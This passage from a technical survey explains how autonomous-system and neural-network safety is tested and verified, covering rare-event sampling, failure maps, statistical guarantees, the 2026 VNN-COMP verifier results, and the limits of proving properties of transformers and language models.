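Suppose the braking car meets a low sun in one encounter out of 10,000, crashes in half of those encounters and never crashes otherwise. Its failure probability is 0.00005, and plain sampling would need two million runs to measure it within 10%. A test program can instead make the sun low in half of its runs. Low-sun runs are then 5,000 times as common as in real driving, so each gets a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. Out of 1,000 runs, about 250 end in a crash, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00005. With this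 method, 300 runs are enough to measure the probability within 10%.

The method fails when q rarely or never samples part of the failure region. Suppose the car also crashes in half of its encounters with freezing fog, which is as rare as the low sun, but the program includes fog in only one run in a million. The true failure probability is then 0.0001. A batch of 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain no fog, so the estimate stays near 0.00005 and looks precise. If one foggy run occurs and ends in a crash, its weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 0.1. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

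*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) limits the damage with a "defensive mixture", which draws a share of the runs from the real conditions. If that share is one tenth, no weight can exceed 10. Analysts can use this maximum weight to calculate an upper limit on the failure probability that holds with a chosen confidence. Fog would still be absent from most batches of 1,000 runs, but the calculated limit is high enough to allow for such gaps.

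### Drawing samples of the failures themselves

The ideal distribution q would contain only failures, in proportion to how often each occurs. Writing it down requires already knowing the failure region, but a diffusion model can learn to approximate it. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), more than 66% of the generated runs failed, even for complicated systems such as a simulated F-16 fighter.

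Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied the idea to a simulated car that crosses an intersection with a noisy sensor while one other vehicle approaches. In each round, their model generates sequences of sensor errors, and they retrain it on those that came closest to a collision. To have real failures for comparison, they also ran plain simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks:

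| Other vehicle comes from | Plain runs | Collisions | Collision rate, plain runs | Collision rate, diffusion model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707,200,000 | 1,028 | 0.00015% | 21% | 0.80 |
| North | 2,500,000 | 1,892 | 0.076% | 0.48% | 0.90 |
| West | 50,000,000 | 1,083 | 0.0022% | 0.94% | 0.43 |
| East | 11,000,000 | 1,017 | 0.0092% | 1.6% | 0.78 |

Coverage measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variety among the real failures also appears among the generated ones. In the southern scenario, training the model took 16 hours on one graphics processor, and an older method that fits a bell curve to the failures found none. The model did worse in the western scenario, where it missed much of the variety. Wang and colleagues could see this only because plain simulation had supplied over 1,000 real collisions. If a system's failures were too rare to collect this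 way, nobody would know what the model had left out.

The car itself can also use such samples to plan its driving. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) uses faster copies of the models to generate possible failures while a simulated car drives. A planner that takes these into account fails less often than a standard driving model.

### A map for a runway detector

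A collection of failures doesn't show where the failure region ends. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, find the boundary with a surrogate, a statistical model that is much quicker to run than the simulator. For every point in the space of conditions, the surrogate gives a predicted chance of failure and a measure of its own uncertainty, which is low near points already tested and higher elsewhere. In each round, the algorithm picks three new points to simulate:

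1. the point where the surrogate is most uncertain, so that no part of the space goes unexplored;
2. a point where the predicted chance of failure is near 50%, which is where the boundary should be;
3. a random point from the predicted failure region, drawn according to how often its conditions occur in use.

Early on, the algorithm also favours common conditions when choosing the first two points, but this preference fades with each round. After choosing all three points, it runs the system at each one and refits the surrogate.

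Moss and colleagues tested the criteria separately on an artificial problem with two square failure regions, using 90 runs each time. With boundary refinement alone, the estimated failure probability was off by 94%, because the algorithm can use all its runs on one region and never find the other. With exploration alone, the estimate was off by 4.4%, but only 4% of the runs were failures. With all three criteria, the error fell to 3.6%, and 30% of the runs were failures.

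They then mapped the failures of a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during an automatic landing. They varied the angle of descent and the distance to the runway, generated the images in X-Plane, and counted a failure when the network missed the runway. Of 999 runs, 571 failed, compared with about six expected from plain sampling. The estimated failure probability settled at 0.58% after just over 400 runs. Plain sampling would have needed about 17,000 runs to measure it within 10%.

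The 0.58% estimate comes from evaluating the surrogate at 250,000 grid points and weighting each by how common it is, so it leaves out any failure region that the surrogate misses. The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of approaches. Moss and colleagues assumed that descent angles centre on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, which puts about 0.13% of approaches above 4.5 degrees. With a standard deviation of 1 degree, that share would be 6.7%, about 50 times as high. They recommend learning these distributions from flight records and checking the simulator by flying some of the mapped points that are safe to fly.

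### Boundaries drawn at a proportion

A sharp line between passing and failing makes sense only if the same conditions always give the same result. They may not, because simulators randomize some things, such as where pedestrians walk, and because a network can respond very differently to two nearly identical inputs. For these reasons, *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) defines the boundary by the proportion of points in a region that lead to a violation. A region is "5%-unsafe" if more than 5% of its points do, and an expert chooses the percentage to suit the application.

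To find out which side of the boundary a point is on, they simulate nearby points and count the violations. This can take many runs. If one run out of 20 fails, the measured proportion is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval they use extends from about 1% to 24%.

The program, MLCSHE, evolves two populations, one of driving scenarios and one of things a detector might report, such as a pedestrian who moves from one place to another. It simulates pairs from the two populations, scores each pair by how close the local proportion of failures is to the threshold, and breeds new members from those that did best. In tests on a simulated car, it found more distinct stretches of the boundary than random search or an ordinary genetic algorithm with the same search budget.

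The program generates the detector's reports itself, so the map doesn't depend on any particular network and stays valid after retraining, unlike Moss and colleagues' map of one runway detector. Some of the generated reports may never occur in practice, but these only waste simulations.

In their October 2026 agenda, Zheng and colleagues also call for testers to deliberately work near boundaries, including the edges of a component's contract, the edges of a region proved safe, and the point at which a system switches to a degraded mode. Tests there can show, for example, how uncertain a detector may become before the car should stop relying on it. Zheng and colleagues count a threshold set this way as empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee.

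When there are many conditions, a map becomes hard to read, and a formula can describe the failures better. In *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, Corso (2021) evolves signal temporal logic formulas about the disturbances until the runs that satisfy them tend to fail. For the braking car, one result might be G(e ≥ 5) over the first second, where e is the error in the measured gap in metres. This would mean that the car tends to crash if its sensor overstates the gap by at least 5 m throughout that second. Wang and colleagues object that methods of this kind concentrate on the most likely failures and generally miss the variety of the rest.

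### Where a sample size of 381 comes from

Of the estimates and maps above, only the one that uses a defensive mixture has a guaranteed limit on its error. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolbox that calculates how many runs such a limit requires. One example is TaxiNet with random noise added to every pixel. The aircraft started 5 m from the centreline, and after taxiing 100 m it had to be within 1 m of the line in at least 90% of runs.

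For every distance, one can plot the proportion of runs that end within that distance of the line. An inequality from 1956 says that with N independent runs, the chance that this measured curve differs from the true one by more than ε at any point is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting this chance to β and solving for N gives:

N ≥ ln(2/β)/(2ε²)

For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, this is 7.601/0.02 = 380.05, so 381 runs are needed, which took two hours. With 99.9% confidence, every proportion on the measured curve is then within ten percentage points of the true value. TaxiNet did not meet the requirement. To include 90% of the runs, the limit had to rise from 1 m to 1.9 m. Since the curve may be off by ten points, this guarantees only that at least 80% of all runs end within 1.9 m.

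The toolbox also offers the scenario approach, which takes the worst of N random runs as the limit. For TaxiNet, that limit was 2.25 m. The general formula requires 126 runs for 99.9% confidence that at least 90% of future runs will stay within the limit. That is more than necessary when only one number has to be found, as it is here, and 66 runs would be enough because 0.9⁶⁶ is below 0.001.

| Permitted error | Runs for the whole curve | Runs for the scenario approach |
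|---|---|---|
| 10% | 381 | 126 |
| 1% | 38,005 | 1,251 |
| 0.1% | 3,800,452 | 12,510 |

Reducing the permitted error to a tenth requires 100 times as many runs for the curve and ten times as many for the scenario approach. At one failure in a billion, even the scenario approach would need about 12.5 billion runs.

Li, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, combine the scenario approach with a proof. They train a small network to predict how close a simulated car will come to other road users, and use random runs to find a limit on the prediction error. They then use a network verifier to check whether the predicted distance, minus this error, is large enough under all conditions. If it is, they can say with 99.9% confidence that the car avoids a collision in at least 99% of cases. Random runs alone could support that statement.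 The verifier helps when the check fails, because it can then divide the conditions into cells and show which are safe for the small network.

Li and colleagues' experiments also show how easily such a guarantee can cover less than it seems to. In one scenario, the car stopped in the middle of the road for no reason in 26 of 3,000 runs. They reported this as a fault and discarded those runs before retraining the small network. The discarded runs were 0.87% of the total, nearly all of the 1% that the guarantee allows for failures.

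Conformal prediction gives similar guarantees by ranking past errors. Suppose engineers have measured a detector's largest error in each of 99 runs. If the next run is exchangeable with these, meaning that every order of the 100 runs is equally likely, its error has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the past errors. This guarantee holds for any network and any pattern of errors. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) makes its runs exchangeable by drawing a new starting state and new disturbances for each simulation. Successive moments of a single run wouldn't be exchangeable, because each resembles the one before.

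A guarantee is also possible when some test runs fail. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) proves that after N independent runs with k failures, the probability that the system is safe follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. With two failures in 1,000 runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.63%. With no failures, the formula gives the 3/n rule.

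### If conditions change, or an attacker chooses them

All these guarantees assume that the test runs come from the same distribution as the runs in deployment. A counterexample doesn't depend on this assumption. If the simulator was accurate, the system fails in the conditions that produced the counterexample, however rare they are.

A failure map also remains valid when only the frequency of conditions changes. If an airline starts flying steeper approaches, engineers can weight Moss and colleagues' map by how often each angle now occurs and get a new failure probability without running the detector again. They can't do this for fog if all the images showed clear weather.

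How much a statistical guarantee weakens depends on how much conditions change. *When Environments Shift* (2026) measures this change as a distance between the distributions of test conditions and new conditions. One such distance, total variation, is the largest change in the probability of any event. If it is 0.05, a system that was safe in 99% of test conditions is safe in at least 94% of the new ones. Even a small shift can greatly weaken a guarantee about rare failures. A total variation of 0.001 could raise a failure rate of one in a million to about one in 1,000.

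Deploying a new controller can cause such a shift. Suppose engineers use runs of an old controller to estimate a limit on the error of a learned car model, then design a new controller that relies on that limit. The new controller may take the car into states the old one rarely visited, where the limit no longer holds. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) update the controller in stages and calculate how much the model's error can grow at each stage. They include that growth in the next limit, so the guarantee carries over from one controller to the next.

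*Neural Barriers* (2026) instead recalculates the limit during operation from a queue of recent measurements. One of its two ways of deriving the limit avoids an approximation but gives wider limits and a more cautious controller. Recalculating the limit should work for a road that gradually gets wetter, but it can't prepare a car for its first patch of ice, because no measurement in the queue comes from ice.

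An attacker chooses conditions rather than drawing them at random. If a detector fails on one image in a million and an attacker finds such an image and shows it to the car, the car fails every time. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues added random noise to TaxiNet's images, so their percentages don't apply to noise designed by an attacker. Falsification imitates an attack most closely, but the attacker may have a better search method or more time. A proof of local robustness covers attacks, but only for changes smaller than its δ. A map helps only if the attack changes a variable on one of its axes. The runway detector's map covers angles and distances, and painting a false marking on the tarmac changes neither.

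## How large a network can be verified, and can the verifier be trusted?

Testers can run a thousand trials on a large network almost as easily as on a small one, but proofs can become much harder as networks grow. VNN-COMP, a yearly contest between verifiers, is the best public measure of what they can prove. Its most recent edition was held in July 2026, and the regular track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, grouped into 24 benchmarks. For each problem, a verifier receives a network, a set of inputs and a requirement on the outputs. It must prove the requirement or return a counterexample before time runs out.

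A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong one costs 150, while "unknown" and timeouts score nothing. The organizers then scale each benchmark so that the best tool on it gets 100, which means that a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080. Ladner and colleagues give results for 13 tools, including these five:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Problems solved | Wrong answers | Score |
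|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 | 1,725.5 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 14 | 665.3 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack, computes CROWN's bounds and then stops. It still solved 46% of the problems, so nearly half can be solved without branching. Almost a third of the problems come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with only 4,000 parameters (the trained numbers in a network). α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of those and 90.9% of the rest.

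Verifiers have improved greatly on the ACAS Xu networks. In 2017 Reluplex spent about ten days on them and abandoned five of its checks. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, including property φ7, which Reluplex never finished checking. Faster hardware accounts for part of the gain.

### A verifier written by an AI

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, the AI coding tool that also wrote ScenicProver's drone proofs. They call it "vibe-coded" because an AI wrote the code under their direction. It combines known techniques, such as bound propagation, star sets and mixed-integer programming, with what they think may be a new branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. Vibecheck solved only 56 fewer problems than α,β-CROWN, which builds on research going back to 2018.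 An older verifier from the same university, nnenum, solved 1,378 problems and gave 58 wrong answers, though it ran without a graphics processor.

Two experts with an AI can now build a competitive verifier in a couple of months. It is harder to say whether anyone should rely on that verifier's proofs. Lean checked every proof that Claude Code wrote for ScenicProver, but the competition had no such check for Vibecheck's 1,947 proofs.

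### Who chooses the problems

Anyone may propose a benchmark, and it enters the regular track if at least half of the competing teams vote for it. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, one of them jointly with another group, and Bak was involved in proposing three. They know the field well, but they have little reason to propose networks that no tool can handle. Some proposers also shrank their networks. The object detector is a version of the well-known YOLOv2 that has a much smaller core network and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The vision transformers, which use the same kind of architecture as language models, have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters.

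The choice of problems can also make a verifier look worse. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems for six image classifiers, and it solved 95% of them within 1,000 seconds each. For the competition he picked 60 of them, including 36 that had taken over 100 seconds or timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 63% of these with a limit of about six minutes per problem. The verifier and the networks were the same in both cases, so α,β-CROWN's overall rate of 93.8% does not predict how often it will succeed on an engineer's own network.

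The input sets can be very small too. In one benchmark, verifiers check whether a classifier still recognizes indoor objects when the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the benchmark's 100 problems, but a robot's camera moves much farther than that between frames.

### Small networks can be harder than large ones

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty:

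| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

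VGG16, an image classifier, is by far the largest network in the competition, but it comes with only 18 problems, some of which let just one pixel change. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) reports that the largest problems in Bak's original set let over 95,000 of the 150,528 input values change. The largest in the 2026 set let all of them change, although Ladner and colleagues do not give the size of the permitted change.

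α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 in 9 to 26 seconds each and needed more than 1,000 seconds for each of the other three. PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved the same 15 and none of the other three. If one pixel changes slightly, nearly every unit in the network stays active or stays inactive, so the network is almost linear over that input set. The verifier then has little to do beyond multiplying some very large matrices. The nearly constant times suggest that most of the 15 easier problems are of this kind.

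The drone controller has about 500,000 times fewer parameters, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything about it. Its verification problems cover rings of states around the target rather than the neighbourhood of one point, and the time limit averaged under 30 seconds.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends more on how many units are undecided over the input set than on the parameter count. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University show this with Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more undecided units while computing the same function. The same properties hold for the rewritten network, but they are harder to prove. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems in the Relusplitter benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks, while PyRAT solved 78%.

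The number of inputs matters because a verifier can split a small input space directly. Halving every input range once gives four pieces for a lattice network with two inputs and 32 for ACAS Xu, which has five, but more than 10⁹²⁴ for a photograph with 3,072 values. A lattice network with 67 million parameters can therefore be easier to verify than a transformer with 70,000, which also contains operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

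Verifiers also run into memory limits on very large networks. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* proposes breaking one large proof into a sequence of smaller ones. A verifier might first prove that the early layers' outputs stay within some set, then prove that the later layers are safe for everything in that set. If the second proof fails, the set may be too large, so the algorithm refines it and tries again.

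### Two brightness steps

Kaulen's 60,000 problems give a better picture of what verifiers can prove about image classifiers, because they cover 10,000 test images for each network. He trained the networks specifically to make them provably robust. The images are small photographs, from 32 by 32 to 64 by 64 pixels, and the permitted change is a number of brightness steps out of 255:

| Data and permitted change | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
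|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The best result is therefore a proof for about two thirds of the images, against changes that a person would hardly notice. The 2,994 timeouts alone used almost 35 days of computing.

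The timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. At two steps, the standard CIFAR-10 network is robust on at least 66.0% of the images, and on as many as 72.6% if it is robust in every case that timed out. For the wide network, the range is 60.3% to 74.6%. The wide network may be more robust, but the ranges overlap, so we can't tell from these results.

A benchmark closer to safety-critical use has 45 robustness problems for networks that recognize traffic signs, with permitted changes of 1 to 15 steps. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them, and no tool proved robustness for any of the 45.

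*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) measured the largest change to an input for which a verifier could prove robustness on several networks from the 2021 competition. These changes were much smaller than the distances between real images of the same class, so a proof around one photograph of a cat will rarely cover another.

### How many of the proofs are false?

Eight of the 13 tools gave wrong answers in the regular track, 1,135 in total. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 of them, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. The other 12 tools gave 180, or about 0.7% of their answers. NeuralSAT's 86 wrong answers on the sentence-classifier benchmark reduced its score there from 89 to zero. Without them, it would have placed third.

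These counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. False proofs matter far more for safety. α,β-CROWN's one mistake was presumably an invalid counterexample, because no other tool answered that problem, and the rules count a proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

If so, no other tool refuted any of α,β-CROWN's 1,982 proofs. The 3/n rule would then put its rate of false proofs below 0.15%, with 95% confidence. This is roughly the kind of evidence Littlewood and Strigini complained nobody collects, and not far from the 99.9% certainty needed for an airliner in the earlier calculation. But the rule holds only if the problems are a random sample of those an engineer would face and another tool would have exposed every false proof.

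The second assumption is doubtful. SobolBox, one of the 13 tools, does not prove its "safe" answers. It samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values and returns "safe" if those values satisfy the requirement. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", yet SobolBox received credit for 204 of them, including 115 on ACAS Xu. Because a right answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses 150, a guess raises the expected score if it is more than about 94% likely to be right.

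The results for vision transformers are more troubling. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT took between 0.8 and 1.2 seconds on each of the first 85, including dozens that α,β-CROWN could not settle in 100 seconds. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its developers may have found a much better method for transformers, or some of the proofs may be false. The competition results can't be used to determine which, because the benchmark's creators had removed the images for which an attack easily found a counterexample.

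One remedy is to test verifiers on problems whose answers are known in advance. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generates logic puzzles of this kind and turns them into networks, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Half of the 100 puzzles have a solution. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 correctly, while SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers. SoundnessBench, from α,β-CROWN's developers, contains counterexamples placed where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT seven, while NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers. Such tests can reveal bugs, but a verifier that passes them may still fail on a different kind of network.

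### The network on paper and the network that runs

Some disagreements between tools come from rounding. The small network from earlier has a maximum output of exactly 1, so it is safe if a specification counts only outputs of at least 1.00005 as failures. But earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, one tool could correctly return the input (1, 1), whose output is 1, as a counterexample, while another correctly declared the network safe.

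Since 2026 a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organizers run the network on that input with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output misses the failure condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. This makes the scoring consistent, but Ladner and colleagues point out that the standard program also rounds, so in very close cases the verdict still depends on the software.

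A network on a vehicle has the same rounding problem. Near 1, neighbouring numbers in 32-bit arithmetic are about 0.0000001 apart, and the errors add up over millions of operations. A proved margin of 0.2 can withstand a lot of rounding, but a margin of 0.00000001 may turn out negative when the network runs on the real machine. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) exploits these errors to efficiently find inputs to an ordinary trained network that contradict a complete verifier's claims of robustness. The paper also designs networks that cause an incomplete verifier to give wrong results.

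Szász and colleagues built networks for which every verifier they tested gave wrong results, and they therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output that exact arithmetic would give. It is practically sound if they contain whatever the deployed machine computes, even when the order of operations varies from run to run. They prove that interval analysis and its variants can be theoretically sound without being practically sound, and argue that practical soundness takes much more computation.

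The pursuit of speed can work against soundness. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for the version that runs on ordinary processors. They entered PyRAT in competition on a machine without a graphics processor in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, but used a machine with one in 2026.

Another approach is to verify the program itself. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) argue in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that engineers must prove the software implementation correct before using a network in a safety-critical system. They look to general software verifiers, which can handle floating-point arithmetic and other low-level details of the code. Such a proof would apply to the code that runs on the vehicle, but the verifier has to model every rounding step as well as every unit.

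### Proofs that another program can check

If a verifier recorded its proof in a certificate, a much simpler program could check the proof, and nobody would have to trust the verifier. For the small network's original requirement, that f never exceeds 1.2, the certificate could list the three cases from branch and bound and show that f cannot exceed 1.2 in any of them. When both units are active, f is 2x₁ − 1, so a failure would require 2x₁ to exceed 2.2. Multiplying the constraint x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, so a failure is impossible. For this case, the certificate has to contain only the multiplier 2 and the constraint it applies to.

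Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The checker multiplies the constraints, adds them up, checks that the sum is a contradiction and confirms that the cases cover every input. It can use exact fractions, so rounding inside the verifier no longer matters. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can produce certificates of this kind. Researchers have rewritten its checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, so that they could prove the checker correct.

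Certificates can be very long. In the test of Beta-CROWN described earlier, the verifier examined about 208,000 branches per problem, and a certificate would need an entry for every final case. Certificates also don't cover rounding error in the deployed network, so an engineer would have to bound that error separately and check that the proved margin exceeds it.

In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want to require a certificate for every "safe" answer. SobolBox's 204 answers would then receive no credit, and a checker could determine whether ACT's 200 proofs are valid.

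## What can be proved about large language models?

VGG16, the largest network in the 2026 verification competition, has 138 million parameters. The largest language models with public weights have around a trillion, about 7,000 times as many. A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a reply, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

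Language models pose other obstacles to verification besides size, and some may be worse. Verifiers proved most of the VGG16 problems despite the network's size because very little of the input could change. Language models contain operations that are hard to bound, take inputs that can't change by small amounts, and produce long outputs that nobody knows how to specify.

### Attention loosens the bounds

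Nearly all language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. For each token, attention gives a score s to every token it can draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of what those tokens contribute. The function that turns scores into weights is called softmax:

weight of token j = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_K))

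A transformer computes each attention score by multiplying quantities that all depend on the input text. If two of these quantities are always equal to each other and lie between −1 and 1, their product is never negative, but a verifier that treats them as independent must allow for a product of −1. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) gives these products and softmax as the reasons transformers are harder to verify than ordinary networks.

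Suppose the only constraint on the attention scores of four tokens is that each lies between −1 and 1. A token's attention weight can reach 0.71 when its score is 1 and the others are −1. A verifier that keeps a separate range for each weight must allow all four to be 0.71 at once, a total of 2.84, although real weights add up to 1. With 128 tokens, the total would be about 7. The verifier then computes the next layer's ranges from these inflated ones.

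Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, removed part of this error. They proved that the smallest possible weighted average occurs when every score is at one end of its range and the tokens with the smallest contributions have the high scores. For K tokens, a program that sorts the contributions therefore has to try only K + 1 combinations, which is 129 instead of 2¹²⁸ for 128 tokens. But on artificial test problems, the method certified 18% of cases with four tokens, 5.3% with eight, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also proved that no verifier can get a tighter limit from the separate score ranges alone, so a verifier has to track how the scores vary together to do better.

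The number of tokens doesn't alone determine how many inputs can be certified, though. On small networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the same method certified 78% of images divided into 16 tokens and 93% of images divided into 49. With all ten digits and 16 tokens, it certified only 1.2%.

Depth makes matters worse. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, use sets that record how scores vary together and that keep the weights adding up to 1. They tested GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, and GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million. The question was whether the token with the largest attention weight stays the same when the numbers that represent the input change slightly. They also ran attacks, which give an upper limit on the share of cases that any method could certify:

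| Model and layer | Certified by their method | Certified by CROWN | Upper limit from attacks | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first layer | 70.2% | 43.5% | 72.7% | 5 |
| GPT-2, second layer | 47.9% | 0.2% | 78.1% | 22 |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 41.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 2,700 |

CROWN was already useless at the second of GPT-2's 12 layers. GPT-2 medium has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2, but each sample took over 100 times as long, and the permitted change was only half as large. The second-layer figures are good evidence but not strict proofs, because certificates beyond the first layer depend on an error limit that Zhang and colleagues estimated by sampling and then multiplied by a safety factor. They have a formula for a guaranteed limit, but it is looser.

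### A box around a sentence

A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Turning "the brakes are safe" into "the brakes are unsafe" replaces one word and reverses the meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. The number of changed tokens is therefore a poor measure of the distance between prompts. Listing every prompt is also impractical. GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens.

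Most verifiers avoid the problem by starting one step into the model, where it has replaced each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers can change slightly, so a verifier can draw a box around them and check local robustness as it would for an image. But users can type only tokens, which correspond to isolated points in the space of embeddings. In Zhang and colleagues' main tests, the box reached 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest other token, so the proof covered no prompt that anyone could type except the original.

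A larger box that holds both "stop" and "halt" also holds the points between them, which no text produces, and perhaps a word with an unrelated meaning. It may still leave out other ways of saying "stop". The box is therefore neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation of the sentences that mean the same thing, so neither a proof nor a counterexample over the box settles the engineer's question.

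Zhang and colleagues also tried a shape that fits the sentences more closely. It encloses the embeddings of five paraphrases with the same number of tokens. These embeddings can spread up to 3,500 times as far as the small box. They tested the shape on BERT-tiny, a two-layer network that judges whether a film review is positive. Two of its attention heads, the parts of a layer that each compute their own set of weights, had looked equally stable over the small box. Over the paraphrases, one kept its largest weight on the same token in 43% to 57% of cases and the other in 0% to 57%. The new shape contains at least five real sentences, but also every mixture of them.

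The same gap affects the sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition, on which α,β-CROWN solved every problem. Each classifier takes a sentence embedding as input, and the proofs don't cover the much larger model that computes the embedding.

For whole transformers, the best results still concern small boxes of inputs. Researchers published general linear bounds for attention in 2020. Zhang and colleagues have now certified BERT-tiny's classification of 95% of reviews, at 0.7 seconds per review, and attacks showed that at most 98% could be certified. For GPT-2, they certified on 45 of 50 prompts that the predicted next token remains more likely than the 19 next most likely ones, but on only 20 prompts when they included the entire vocabulary. No attack contradicted a certificate in 450 tests. As far as they know, nobody had previously verified the output of a transformer this large, but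 GPT-2 is about 8,000 times smaller than a trillion-parameter model, and each certificate covers only a single predicted token.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Bound propagation does not use the algorithm a network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is a field that tries to work out that algorithm, and its findings can be used in proofs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to report the largest number in a list.

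The most direct way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. If each entry can take 64 values, this requires about 17 million runs for a list of four and about 10¹⁸ for a list of ten. An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. For example, if attention gives more weight to larger numbers and the rest of the network copies whatever attention selects, a program can check the weights for pairs of numbers instead of complete lists. However, the accuracy proved this way will be lower than the true accuracy.

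Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. A trained network only roughly follows the algorithm that researchers find in it, so no explanation covers all of its behaviour. This limited the proofs, because a short proof has to assume that all the small deviations are harmful, and these worst cases compound from one part of the network to the next.

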